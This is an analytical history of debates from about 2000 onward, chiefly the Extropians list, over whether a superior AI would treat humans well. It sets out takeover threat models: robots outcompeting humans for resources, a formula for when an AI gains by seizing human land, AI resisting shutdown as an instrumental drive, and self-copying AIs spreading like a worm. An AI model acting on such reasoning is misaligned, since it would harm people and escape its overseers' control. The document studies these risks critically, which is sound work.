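Toth-Fejel (2000), in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, printed Joy's whole essay with comments between the paragraphs. He was an engineer who had been depressed for months after first reading about grey goo, so he took the danger seriously. He thought people could choose not to become dependent, as the Amish do. The Amish are a useful example of people who refuse a technology and prosper, though they live in a country whose government protects their land. He was also angry that Joy had accepted Kaczynski's picture of people without work as "superfluous", and argued that every person has value simply by existing. That is a good reason for an elite to treat people well, but it doesn't ensure that a ruthless elite would.

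### The argument from competition

Joy took his other main argument from Hans Moravec's book *Robot*. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors.
2. Intelligent robots would be superior competitors to humans.
3. So humans would almost certainly not survive an encounter with intelligent robots.

Moravec's example was South America, once an island populated by marsupials, including pouched versions of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama rose, he wrote, northern placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems eliminated nearly all of them within a few thousand years. He argued that in a completely free market, robots would do the same to people without attacking anyone, because robot industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to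 live. Moravec added that real markets aren't completely free, and that governments could tax the robots and support people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while". Toth-Fejel replied that this might last only about eighteen months if computers kept doubling in power.

The first premise is too strong. Kilty called it "utterly wrong", arguing that species survive such encounters even though individuals almost never do. South America partly supports him, since many opossum species still live there and one has spread as far north as Canada. But his example of blue-green algae weakens his case, because they changed the planet's chemistry and drove their competitors to extinction or into "minor environments". The survival of a species is also little comfort if nearly all its members die. Coexistence requires many people to live well, which is much more than the species surviving.

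Ecologists have a standard model of competition, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, that shows what matters. Suppose the available resources could support H humans if there were no robots, or R robots if there were no humans. Let *a* be the effect of one robot on the human food supply, counted in humans, so that if *a* is one half, two robots use up as much as one person. A small human population can grow alongside as many robots as the world will hold if:

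*a* × R < H

Intelligence doesn't appear in this condition. A very clever species that uses different resources does not displace the other, which is why unequal species live side by side everywhere. But R matters as much as *a*. If the world could support a thousand times as many robots as people, each robot would have to take less than a thousandth of what a person needs for the condition to hold.

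Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, relied on this kind of separation. Mike Linksvayer (2000) reported to the Extropians list, in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, that Kelly answered "NO WAY" when asked at a Stanford symposium that April whether robots would replace humanity by 2100. Kelly expected machines to fill many specialised niches, including some that humans used to fill, but he did not expect any single machine to replace a human completely. He gave the example of the calculator, which is far better than any person at arithmetic but useless for most other things.

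This account works well for calculators, but Joy and Moravec were worried about machines that could do everything. Many specialised machines could also together do what one general machine does, and leave people with nothing to sell. Living in different ways doesn't guarantee that two species can coexist, either. Orangutans don't compete with farmers for palm oil, but they lose their forest when farmers clear it to plant oil palms. Similarly, a robot wouldn't want human food, but its owner might want the field for a power station.

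Robots might have good reasons to move away from people. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, expected automated factories to move to places too hot, cold, dry or poisonous for people, and then into space, where sunlight is plentiful and the vacuum suits electronics. In the model, this makes *a* small but R enormous, so even a small effect per robot could matter. People who later followed the machines into space would be in more danger. Moravec expected anything there that fell behind its neighbours to be absorbed by them, and thought this might routinely happen to humans who "dally too long on slow Earth" before transforming themselves and leaving.

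The first premise would be true if Moravec had claimed only that a species is in serious danger when a stronger one needs the same resources, can multiply freely and faces no restraint. Whether this weaker claim applies to humans depends on what robots would want and who would own them.

### Robots are designed

The placental mammals competed with the marsupials because evolution had shaped both to survive and reproduce. Robots did not evolve, and their builders can give them other aims. Moravec had made this point himself in 1993. He wrote that enslaving a human takes force, indoctrination and constant watching, but "a robot can be constructed to enjoy the role". He noted that evolution had already produced worker ants and self-sacrificing mothers.

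He described how this might work in a company run entirely by machines. Powerful reasoning modules would plan, and much simpler modules would rate how desirable each outcome was. The law would require the simple modules to contain something like Asimov's laws, or perhaps all of corporate law, and engineers would adjust them whenever a company found a "creative" reading of those laws. Some machines would still go wrong, through accident or malice, so the law would also require the other companies to act together against an outlaw, by force if necessary. Any company that grew too large would be broken up. Only humans would vote, and they would tax the robots, pay themselves pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age "towards birth".

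Moravec thought that people could live very well for a long time under the right laws, though this is easy to miss in Joy's quotation. He expected trouble mainly from companies and transformed humans that left Earth. Beyond the reach of voters and taxes, they would redesign themselves, and their inbuilt laws would matter less and less. In the end, he wrote, "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter".

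Selection works on robots if they make copies, the copies differ in ways they pass on, and some differences lead to more copies. Engineers could try to prevent any of these. Toth-Fejel suggested keeping a self-copying machine's instructions outside the machine, or coding them so that mutations were impossible. At the symposium, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle described a "broadcast architecture", in which tiny machines wait for instructions from a transmitter and can't act independently. Linksvayer wasn't convinced, because someone who found a security bug could broadcast bad instructions.

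These safeguards suit a simple machine that never needs to improve. A robot that redesigns itself can't have a frozen design, so its builders would have to fix its goals and let everything else change. The robot might help keep its goals fixed, since it could check each copy's goals against its own, which no animal can do. But this depends on the builders having given it the right goals, and Joy doubted that they could design anything so reliable.

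A further problem remains even if every robot does exactly what its owner tells it. A company that wants to beat its rivals will build robots that bid for land and energy on its behalf. The price of both could then rise beyond what people who own nothing can afford. People who own shares in the company would be fine. Moravec mentioned a proposal by James Albus, who headed automation research at the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. So for obedient robots, the second premise is a claim about property and taxes, and Moravec's pensions are a reasonable answer to it. Pensions wouldn't work if the robots disobeyed, because the people paying them out would have no way to collect the tax.

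### Would the machines arrive, and could humans keep up?

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised the symposium, which took place on 1 April 2000. Zero Powers (2000), *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?*, announced it to the Extropians list five days earlier. It was free and open to the public, and a webcast followed. The Foresight Institute's *controversial spiritual robots debate now online* called the symposium the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years. Kelly later wrote, in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, that "the question was serious".

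Linksvayer heard two debates. In one, Kurzweil and Moravec expected human-level machines fairly soon, while the computer scientists John Holland and John Koza expected them much later. In the other, Joy, with some support from Koza, argued for giving up dangerous technology, while Merkle, Moravec and Kurzweil argued against it. Joy put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50%, but he argued mainly about pathogens that a disturbed person could make in a basement, so the audience heard much more about plagues than about a superior species.

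Holland said that people understood intelligence too poorly to build it. He compared it with fusion power, on which governments had spent billions over five decades without a good enough theory. When he asked Kurzweil why software should improve as fast as hardware, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools. Koza had used simulated evolution to produce programs that imitated tiny pieces of human perception or thought, and found that producing each one took about 10^15 operations, or months on ordinary computers. Linksvayer pointed out that once a program has learned something, anyone can copy it, so the learning has to be done only once.

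Raj Reddy, who founded Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, doubted that society would "invest billions of dollars to create robots that exceed human capabilities", according to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*. But society may never have to make that decision, because robots could improve step by step without anyone aiming for a superhuman one. Moravec told the symposium that he expected factory vehicles that map their own surroundings to arrive within five years. A robot vacuum cleaner for the home would follow, then machines with arms, and later machines that could learn. He expected the success of each to encourage work on the next.

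Some philosophers rejected the whole idea. When Joy first heard Kurzweil's forecast, in a hotel bar in 1998, John Searle answered that it couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. But a robot could outbid people for land without being conscious, so the argument from competition holds even if Searle was right. A stronger objection is that no computer could match human abilities at all. Critics later cited fifty years of failure as evidence, but that evidence is much weaker now that computers can hold conversations and write programs beyond the ability of any machine in 2000.

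Toth-Fejel argued that Joy and Moravec had overlooked a third possibility, that people who understood intelligence well enough to build it could also improve their own. This would answer the argument from competition if people could improve themselves as quickly as they improved machines. They probably couldn't, because an engineer can copy, change and test a program in an afternoon, whereas experiments on a living brain are slow and dangerous. People might also build intelligence without understanding it, as happened on a small scale with Koza's method. And enhanced humans would be superior competitors to anyone who refused enhancement or couldn't afford it. For this reason, Moravec wanted people who exceeded certain limits to leave Earth.

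The computer designer Danny Hillis gave a more relaxed answer when Joy flew to Los Angeles to ask him about merging with robots. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Gradual change gives people time to object, but it could still end with humans dying out.

### Relinquishment

Joy considered whether people could escape into space, but most would have to stay behind, and the dangers might follow those who left. He also considered shields, such as the immune system for the biosphere that Eric Drexler had proposed against dangerous nanomachines, but he feared that the shield itself might attack living things. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, in which people agree not to develop technologies that are too dangerous or pursue certain kinds of knowledge.

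organism.earth's *will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100* has a transcript of Moravec's reply at the symposium. Moravec thought that defences evolve after attacks, as immune systems evolved after the first parasites. Knowledge of how to make dynamite had spread everywhere, and society had learned to cope with the occasional bomber. If someone released an engineered disease, there might be "considerable damage", but then perhaps a thousand times as many people would work against it as had made it. This is a plausible answer to most plagues, although a defence that people build afterwards requires enough of them to survive the first attack. It doesn't work for a superior species, because the defenders would no longer be more capable than the thing attacking them.

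Like Vinge, he thought competition would defeat any ban, and he put the chance of stopping these technologies at "essentially zero". He recalled an American business slogan of the 1980s, "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate." If he was right, relinquishment would fail, but competition would also put pressure on his own plan for companies with built-in laws and high taxes. He had seen this problem in 1993, noting that communities that taxed robots too heavily would drive them away. Taxing an industry is still easier than banning it, because a company that pays the tax can keep making money.

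Joy could point to precedents. The United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally, and treaties in 1972 and 1993 banned biological and chemical weapons. He thought governments had agreed to give up these weapons partly because others could easily copy them once they existed. The 1972 treaty is a poor model for enforcement, though, because it had no inspection system and the Soviet Union kept running a huge weapons programme after signing it. Joy also described the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control in 1946.

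Joy admitted that compliance would be harder to verify than it had been with nuclear weapons. Governments had developed those in a few laboratories, and tests left measurable radioactivity. But companies everywhere would want robots, and the same research would serve both harmless and dangerous products. Joy called for inspections "on an unprecedented scale", online as well as in laboratories, with new protection for trade secrets, an ethical oath for scientists and engineers, and whistle-blowers willing to suffer for what they revealed. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. Linksvayer found that Joy gave hardly any details at the symposium, apart from one mention of making companies strictly liable for the harm they cause. Liability might deter a company from causing damage it would have to pay for, but nobody could enforce it after human extinction.

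For robots, the hardest part would be defining what people had given up. An inspector can recognise a vat of anthrax, but can't tell from reading a program that learns to drive a lorry whether it is a step towards a robot species. Under Moravec's plan, every useful robot is such a step. The agreement would have to either ban a great deal of ordinary software or leave open a path to a robot species.

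Karin disagreed with most of Joy's analysis and didn't believe that engineers were bound to create a race of hostile robots, but he gave no argument against the forecast. He was more interested in who should decide how technology is used. He wrote that vets were already putting identity chips in pets, and asked whether it would be right to put them in small children, or to track everyone all the time. He thought the people who develop a technology have a duty to explain its benefits and discuss its dangers, and he praised Joy for doing so. That is a good reason to have the debate Joy had asked for, but it doesn't settle what to do if some developers carry on after the debate ends.

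Joy might give up nanorobots, Toth-Fejel wrote, but how could he guarantee that nobody else would pursue them "without turning into a wolf yourself"? Somebody would have to punish companies that cheated and deal with any country that refused to sign. Relinquishment is therefore a form of control by force, although Joy presented it as an agreement. That doesn't make it wrong, since people accept force behind many laws, and Bill Hibbard later argued for regulating AI. But the amount of force needed depends on how many people refuse, and Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, expected the disagreement to end in a world war.

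Toth-Fejel hoped that none of this would be necessary. He believed that ethics has a mathematical basis, citing the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on why cooperation is advantageous, and expected truly intelligent robots to work out the Ten Commandments for themselves, including the duty to honour their parents. In Axelrod's tournaments, however, the players met repeatedly and could punish one another for cheating, so robots that no longer needed or feared humans would need some other reason to be kind.

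## Whether a superior machine would have reason to be friendly: the exchange of September 2000

On 5 September 2000, in a thread that had begun as congratulations to Yudkowsky and his colleagues, an Extropians list member called Zero Powers said he could see what people would gain from a friendly machine. "But why would the AI want to be friendly to us?" he asked. His question became a subject line, *Why would AI want to be friendly?* (2000), and people were still arguing under it a month later.

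Zero Powers did not fear a malevolent superintelligence like the Blight in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. But when he imagined himself in a superior machine's place, he thought he would find humans unworthy of his attention. He would feel exploited if they asked him to work on their "puny, little problems" when he could be out exploring.

List members offered several reasons to expect better treatment than this. Yudkowsky and Leitl rejected nearly all of them, though they agreed on little else.

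### Evolved feelings

Yudkowsky answered that Zero Powers would feel that way because he was "an evolved human". People notice cheats and resent exploitation because doing so helped their ancestors. Nobody had shown that a designed mind would have the same tendencies, so a person's guess about his own feelings was no evidence of what the machine would do. For the rest of the month, list members accused one another of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to something without evidence that it has them.

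A member who signed as xgl had already applied the same objection to kind feelings. xgl wrote that a superintelligence would not be grateful to its makers, because it would have "no parents, no siblings, no competition, no breast-feeding". The objection therefore removes a reason for hope as well as a reason for fear, and xgl would approach even the best superintelligence "with fear and trembling".

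Michael Lorrey thought it was reasonable to expect gratitude. He argued that humans are a product of evolution, so any machine they built would be too. It would understand that it owed its existence to its creators and still needed their help to become independent, much as an adolescent does. It would then learn how markets work and help people in return for processing power and autonomy. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had shaped the builders, but this did not mean the machine would behave like them. Lorrey had also assumed that the machine would want independence, without explaining where that desire would come from.

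Lorrey made a better argument in his next post, predicting that programmers would base the first superintelligence on the human mind because it was the one design known to work and programmers hate to start from nothing. This is a claim about what builders will do, so it can't be dismissed as anthropomorphism. Yudkowsky said he did borrow from the human mind, though not blindly, and that the self-serving parts were easy to spot. If so, whether the machine has humanlike feelings depends on who builds it and how well they understand what they are copying.

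Zero Powers then turned the charge on Yudkowsky, who seemed to think an AI would be friendly to people who were friendly to it. Friendship and reciprocation, Zero Powers argued, are "evolved human social constructs" too. Yudkowsky agreed that the AI would not reciprocate. He wanted builders to be friendly because friendly builders would tell the AI the truth and honestly try to help it understand. The AI could then trust them because trusting them was correct. This is sensible, since an AI that catches its builders lying has grounds to doubt everything else they taught it. But honest builders can still make mistakes, and Zero Powers asked who had ever got anything right the first time.

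He also wondered whether a sentient machine would question the fairness of taking orders from ignorant humans, read Ayn Rand, and start looking after its own interests. xgl answered that self-interest is an evolved adaptation, and that a superintelligence would care only about its goal. That may be true of the machine's motives, but the answer is too reassuring about its behaviour. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently powerful goal-seeking systems of any design would develop certain drives, including one to improve themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, applied similar reasoning to survival. An agent is more likely to achieve a future goal if it still exists, so even a machine that places no value on itself may stop people from switching it off.

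### "For lack of anything better to do"

In his first reply, Yudkowsky also gave an argument for optimism. He used "supergoal" for a goal that a mind has for its own sake, and "subgoal" for one that it has for the sake of something else. If all supergoals are ultimately arbitrary, he wrote, a superintelligence should do what people ask "for lack of anything better to do".

As it stands, this doesn't follow. A person with a free afternoon might do a neighbour a favour out of boredom or a liking for approval, but Yudkowsky had just told Zero Powers to leave out such evolved traits. A machine with no goals would do nothing at all. A machine whose goal was to count grains of sand would, by its own standard, have something better to do than answer requests. A machine would obey only if a goal it already had gave it a reason to, and the argument would have to explain where that goal came from.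 Yudkowsky made the same point two days later, when another member suggested that a superintelligence would value diversity. He asked how that goal had got into "an arbitrary piece of source code".

He did have one: "Because the programming team put it there." Yudkowsky had described the idea on 6 September. The programmers would give the AI some initial suggestions and admit that these had no ultimate justification. The AI would keep them until it found a better alternative. It might ask why it existed, but the lack of an answer would not torment it, because nobody would have built in the machinery for torment. On this reading, the AI does as people ask because its builders made it that way, so the original argument describes a successful design and gives no reason to expect good treatment from a machine whose builders failed.

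Yudkowsky had said that if an objective morality exists, the AI would discard the initial suggestions anyway. Zero Powers took this to mean that even if the plan succeeded, there would be "little assurance" of a friendly AI in the end, and he was right about the plan as it stood. People would be safe if there were no objective morality, or if there were one that happened to favour them.

He was less convincing about what would replace the suggestions. He expected the AI to ask what was best for a being of its own kind, and doubted that it would choose to obey "ignoramus humans". But a machine would ask what is best for itself only if it already cared about itself. *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, an August 2005 post to SL4, argued that many debates had been fruitless because people confused having a motivation with thinking about one. Someone who knows why evolution made sugar taste good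 usually still likes sugar, and a machine could likewise understand where its goals came from without wanting to change them.

Franklin Poley thought the matter was simple, since a machine acts according to its programming and people who program a friendly AI will get one. Leitl replied that knowing this is about as much help in predicting what a complex AI will do as knowing that all matter obeys Schrödinger's equation. Andrew Lias worried about a machine that did exactly what its builders had specified. If an AI understood friendliness as keeping humanity alive and as happy as possible, he wrote, it might rewire people's brains so that they could feel only delirious happiness. Lias called this example a science-fiction cliché, but he was concerned that any definition might have consequences that people could not foresee. The next year, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* tried to turn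 the hope of a well-designed AI into a programme of work.

### Humans as spare matter

On 7 September Jon Reeves suggested that Zero Powers had asked the wrong question, and that people should ask why an AI would want to be unfriendly. He argued that exterminating or enslaving several billion people would take even a superintelligence a great deal of time and energy, and he could see no motive for it. He added that most intelligent beings value diversity.

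Yudkowsky agreed that there was no motive. He replied that the danger people were discussing was that the superintelligence would see no particular difference between humans and other matter and "use us for spare parts". On diversity, he said that "most" intelligent beings could only mean most humans, and that the claim was doubtful even for humans.

Reeves had treated extermination as a separate project with its own resources and purpose. But a company that builds a road over an ants' nest pays nothing extra to kill the ants, and would have to pay extra to go round them. Similarly, a machine that is rebuilding its surroundings may find it harder to spare people than to kill them, and it would make the effort only if it cared about them or expected something in return. Leitl described the result, in words that Molloy quoted the next day, as the nearly instant extinction of all biology "as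 a side effect of them going about their business".

An indifferent machine is dangerous only if more matter or energy would help it achieve its goal, so Leitl's prediction requires such a goal as well. A machine whose only goal was to prove one theorem and then stop might never disturb anyone. Yudkowsky had allowed for this in 1998, when he wrote that a superintelligence that neither valued humans nor needed atoms would probably leave people alone.

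Molloy did not dispute the prediction. He had already suggested that people "Let a million gods socialize us", which Leitl called suicide, and homicide against countless others. Molloy replied that extinction would be "worth it" if it guaranteed something so wonderful that it could wipe out all life in passing. He addressed whether machines would make better successors than humans, and gave no reason to think that humans would survive them.

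### What people could offer

A machine might look after people because it gained something from them. Leitl set out on 6 September when self-interested agents cooperate:

- They deal with each other repeatedly.
- Each can recognise the others and remember how they behaved.
- Each measurably profits, so that together they do better than they would apart.

He thought a superintelligence would not meet the last condition. People don't do business with an ant colony under a tree three streets away, because it has nothing they want. Humans would therefore be either hostile to the machine or insignificant to it, which he called "not good odds."

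Molloy replied that smart but poor people go to work for rich dumb people all the time. "Do you work for rabbits?" Leitl asked, wanting to know what people could give a superhuman AI that it couldn't get for itself. Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does comparatively well. But the smart employee in Molloy's example works for the dumb employer because the employer owns the factory and the police keep the employee from taking it.

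Suppose the machine gains *h* a year by trading with people who keep their land and energy, and would gain *m* a year by using that land and energy itself. Taking them costs *c*, once, including the cost of overcoming any resistance. Over *n* years, a machine that cares only about its own gain does better to go on trading if:

*n* × (*m* − *h*) < *c*

If people use their resources better than the machine would, *h* is larger than *m* and trade is always the better choice. If the machine would use them better, trade is better only while the cost of a takeover is high compared with the years ahead. The cost of extermination that Reeves raised is part of *c*. It can delay a takeover, but it can't protect people indefinitely from a machine that plans for a million years.

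A patient machine is therefore no safer than an impatient one, although patience usually helps cooperation. The same dispute came up again in a LessWrong discussion of Goertzel's essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. One commenter argued that an AI that destroyed its partners would give up games of mutual benefit "of potentially infinite length" for a short-term gain. Another asked why an AI should cooperate with others if it could do everything they could, and compared people to *E. coli* bacteria, which a laboratory can grow on demand. The first commenter's argument is a good one against a foolish machine that needs people, but the second was describing a machine for which *h* is close to zero.

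Lorrey's idea that an AI would help people in exchange for processing power is plausible while people still own the computers. During that period, the AI would have a reason to help whatever its goals were, so its good conduct would be poor evidence of how it would behave later.

Molloy also proposed that people should make AIs happy and tell them who was responsible, so that "They'll love us for making them happy." Leitl answered that this would work only while the AIs remained people's equals, which would end soon after they began improving themselves. "You can't reciprocate to a god in any meaningful way," he wrote, and he asked why a god should see people as anything but a feature of the landscape. Turney had seen a similar problem in 1991 with machines that people control through pleasure.

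Bostrom later described one way that dealing with others might change a machine's goals. Partners may refuse a bargain if they can't trust the machine to keep its side, so it might adopt keeping promises as a final goal and let them verify the change. This is a better basis for trust than good conduct, because the machine would keep its promises even when doing so no longer served its other goals. People would still need to have something the machine wanted when it made the change, and be able to verify the change.

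### Compassion

Molloy held that AIs would be friendly "because it's the intelligent way to go". When he pointed to people who had risen above selfishness to "saintly benevolence", Leitl replied that intelligence "just makes the canvass larger". Leitl thought that smarter players do cooperate more with one another, partly because they keep better records of who has cheated them, but that this cooperation leaves out grossly unequal players.

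On 26 September Samantha Atkins tried to answer Leitl's question about the god. She suggested that it might value people because they are intelligent and conscious, if slow, "But then a voice said, 'Go tell it to the chimps.'" She gave the same answer to the idea that it might value them as its creators. She was left hoping that compassion between species "makes really good logical sense" and that the AI's intelligence would naturally lead it there, but she admitted that nobody had worked out why this should happen.

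Our treatment of chimpanzees is good evidence that intelligence and consciousness do not guarantee kind treatment from a cleverer species. It is weaker evidence about how a machine would treat its creators, since chimpanzees are our cousins and did not make us. Natural selection is a closer comparison, because it produced humans and favoured those who left descendants. People who understand this still use contraception, which suggests that a being can know where it came from, and even what it was for, without feeling any loyalty to its origin.

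Leitl thought the comparison with chimpanzees was too generous to humans. He put the gap in complexity between humans and the most advanced machines at more than the gap between viruses and humans, and noted that people studying the tobacco mosaic virus don't think about ethics. But they may feel free to ignore the virus's interests because it has no feelings, rather than because it is simple. Brent Allsop had drawn this distinction on the first day. He doubted that ants felt much more than a computer does, so he asked people to imagine instead that they had been created by a pack of dogs, which obviously have feelings. Humans could still suffer no matter how complex the machine was. Their suffering would matter to the machine only if it cared about suffering, and greater intelligence would give it more knowledge of suffering without making it care.

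Phil Osborn offered the most elaborate argument for compassion. He wrote that all intelligence is fallible and that a conscious mind corrects itself through perception. It can perceive its own consciousness only when other conscious beings reflect it back in emotional exchange. A predator has to hide part of its nature, which spoils the exchange, so Osborn concluded that any smart conscious being would work out that it should not prey on others. He was less comfortable about a very smart machine that was not conscious. Even if his argument were right, a machine could get its emotional exchange from other machines or from a handful of people, and it would not have to hide anything from the humans it simply got rid of.

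Parents do care for creatures far less capable than themselves, and Leitl had remarked that a flood of natural euphoric chemicals makes this easier. Molloy asked whether engineers could give AIs a digital equivalent, so that they would be smitten with their makers. This is perhaps his best suggestion, because it explains where the affection would come from. But if engineers design the affection in, Molloy no longer needs his claim that friendliness is the intelligent choice.

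By the end of the month, Samantha Atkins thought people could make a superior machine more likely to treat them well, but that there were "utterly no guarantees". Leitl said he would rather have "lots of iron-clad reasons" to expect friendly AIs, but couldn't think of any despite trying hard.

### Copying, mutation and scarcity

In his post of 27 September, Leitl also predicted what AIs would become. The first AI to establish itself in the network would spread mutated copies of itself like a computer worm. It could copy itself much faster than anyone could add computers, so the copies would soon compete for space, and the less fit would be deleted. After enough rounds, the network would contain whatever was best at spreading, whether or not the original builders would have approved of it.

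Molloy asked, "Now who's anthropomorphizing?" He thought it just as likely that AIs would avoid sexuality because it clouds reason, though the next day he suggested that they would have sex and become very friendly as partners. The charge of anthropomorphism doesn't fit Leitl's argument, since bacteria compete in this way without human feelings, and Leitl said he had been thinking of an inoculated Petri dish. Leitl claimed to rely on only two assumptions, the physical limits of computation and the persistence of evolution, by which he meant imperfect reproduction with limited resources.

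Molloy accepted the competition and hoped to use it to make AIs docile. People could let AIs compete for the right to reproduce, breed from the friendliest and terminate the rest, until docility was part of their code. Leitl asked how anyone could supervise a billion AIs and guarantee that none would be hostile in any situation. He later added that only the one AI that entered runaway self-improvement would matter, because it would wipe out all the others. By that reasoning, a cull that caught 99.9% of a million unfriendly AIs would not be enough, because any of the thousand survivors could be that one. Samantha Atkins objected that the method would teach AIs to judge one another and kill those that failed.

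Leitl said the winner would then "radiate", or split into many different kinds. Yudkowsky asked why it would, arguing that splitting into competing kinds would not help a machine to be friendly, to survive, to be happy or to bring about any particular state of the universe. He argued that it would make sense only for a machine with an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify to its own detriment.

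Leitl answered on 2 October that radiation happens whenever things copy themselves imperfectly and resources are limited, whether or not any of them has it as a goal. He is right that selection doesn't need anyone to intend it. But something has to make the imperfect copies, and a machine with other aims has a reason to check its copies for errors, because mutated ones might compete with it. Bostrom later argued more generally that an agent will usually try to keep its goals from changing, because its present goals are more likely to be achieved if it still has them in the future.

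Leitl answered this too, arguing that a machine that remained a single unit would have limited reach, while one that expanded would need distant clones that never went wrong. Rivals might also arrive from outside or emerge inside it. He thought Yudkowsky's side was making "Lots of complex assumptions". Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, left the matter open: an extra copy of an artificial mind would cost almost nothing apart from hardware, so such minds could soon exist in great numbers, but efficiency might favour concentrating the hardware in a single one.

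Leitl and Yudkowsky also imagined different ways of making an AI. Leitl expected researchers to breed it, and told Molloy that competition for the right to reproduce was "how you've made the darn things in the first place". An AI bred this way would descend from the winners of that competition and might well have habits of copying and competing that nobody chose. Yudkowsky planned to write his AI deliberately, with goals that he understood. Leitl's argument is much more persuasive for a bred AI. For it to apply to a designed one, copying errors or outside rivals would have to appear later and get past a machine that is watching for them. Humans do badly in Leitl's picture either way, and do well in Yudkowsky's only if the programmers succeed. When Leitl wrote that an AI could gain nothing from dealing with people except the atoms in their bodies, Samantha Atkins replied that, if so, everyone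 should work to make sure nobody ever built one, and Leitl was himself prepared to use force to prevent it.

### Intelligence and goals since 2000

Molloy's claim that friendliness is the intelligent choice came up again in January 2003. A member of another AI mailing list, quoted by Heflin, had often conjectured that a machine superior to humans would naturally move towards compassion, but was not certain of it. In 2012 Bostrom gave what has become the standard answer, the orthogonality thesis. It holds that a mind of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, so a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach.

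Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A planner can search for the best way to save lives or to make paperclips, and the search process doesn't determine which goal it has. Zero Powers had made the same point in the thread. When Yudkowsky said that curiosity would make an AI better at manipulating reality and so more efficient at being friendly, Zero Powers replied that it would also make an unfriendly AI more efficient.

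Philosophers who believe in objective moral truths might object that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them and feel moved to act on them. Bostrom replies that the objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was wrong, a machine might still have a stronger desire that overrides its moral beliefs, or it might be brilliant at planning but lack whatever faculty perceives moral truth. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning around that preference.

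Defining intelligence to include wisdom and goodness makes an intelligent machine good by definition, but it gives no protection from a machine that has only planning skill, which is what makes a machine powerful. So the thesis is a good reply to the claim that a superintelligence must be friendly. It doesn't show that one would probably be unfriendly, because it concerns which minds are possible and not how likely people are to build each kind. To argue that an unfriendly one is likely, Bostrom relies partly on the separate claim that simple goals are easier to give a machine than humanlike ones. He also allows that a machine made by copying a human brain might inherit its motives, which is close to what Lorrey had expected.

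Some people who doubt that AI is dangerous now accept this much. A sceptic writing for Econlib in 2016 agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", then considered the further claim that almost any goal would give a machine reason to seize resources and hide its intentions. That claim explains why a machine without the malice of science fiction machines would still need what people have.

A superintelligence that cared only slightly about humans might still let them survive, because if it had the resources of a whole solar system, it could leave them the Earth and give up very little. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, answers that making a machine care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the entire problem of aligning it. This claim seems too strong if builders can get a machine's goals roughly right, since a rough copy of human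 values would probably include some concern for humans. It is much more plausible if the goals turn out to be unrelated to anything the builders intended.

People also still make the charge of anthropomorphism. In November 2025 Keith Henson forwarded an essay by Eric Drexler (2025), *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, to the successor of the Extropians list. The essay opens with the point that every intelligence people have known evolved biologically, and that this has shaped their intuitions about intelligence. Henson mentioned that he had given the AI in one of his own stories a few human motives, mainly a wish to be well regarded by humans and other AIs. He wrote that this had seemed like a good idea and asked whether anyone could see how it might go wrong.

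## A guardian machine, a networked society or enhanced humans, 2000 to 2002

Nobody on the Extropians list found a guarantee that a superior machine would treat people well, so some members asked who should hold superior power. Yudkowsky wanted to give it to a single benevolent machine. Alex Bokov preferred a networked human society, and others hoped that people would enhance themselves enough to hold it.

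### The Sysop

Yudkowsky set out his answer in March 2000 while arguing with a list member called den Otter, who thought advanced technology would probably kill everyone sooner or later. Den Otter hoped to survive by uploading, which means copying a mind from a brain into a computer, and then improving himself until he was safe. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) instead proposed a machine called the Sysop Mind, which would give everyone the chance to upload and improve themselves but wouldn't let anyone harm anyone else.

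"Sysop" is short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer. Programs on such a computer can't write directly to one another's memory. They send requests to the operating system, which either carries them out or returns an error. Under a Sysop, people would act on the physical world in much the same way. Someone could pick up a rock without noticing the Sysop's involvement, but an attempt to throw it at a neighbour would fail. The Sysop would have to stay more intelligent than any of the uploads, since a cleverer one might find a way round it. Yudkowsky doubted that the arrangement would feel constricting, because any harmless goal would be as easy to achieve "as if you were the Sysop Mind yourself".

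In September 2000 Yudkowsky explained why he expected a machine to succeed where human institutions fail. He wrote that transhumanists had been proposing defences against grey goo since the 1980s, but that the world lacked enough "backbone" behind the ideas. People who want to prevent a disaster have to think of a plan, invent the technology for it, and then make sure everyone uses it as planned. He expected the last step to be the hardest for a large public network. A superintelligence, he argued, could do all of this itself, quickly and "according to a unified set of motives".

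This is a good argument that a Sysop could enforce its decisions. A government depends on officials who may disobey or take bribes, and it mostly punishes people after the harm is done. But the argument applies equally to a Sysop with bad motives, whose decisions nobody could escape either.

Den Otter asked how list members would react if a government proposed to put a chip in everyone to monitor and correct their behaviour. Yudkowsky answered that this would be unacceptable because humans evolved to be corruptible and have a terrible record with such power. He thought an AI was about as likely to become corrupt as a robot was to develop a sexual interest in people. His answer addressed the fear of a tyrant, but not the risk that the machine would fail in some other way. Den Otter thought a glitch, or an unforeseen process in its alien mind, might lead the Sysop to drop its instructions altogether.

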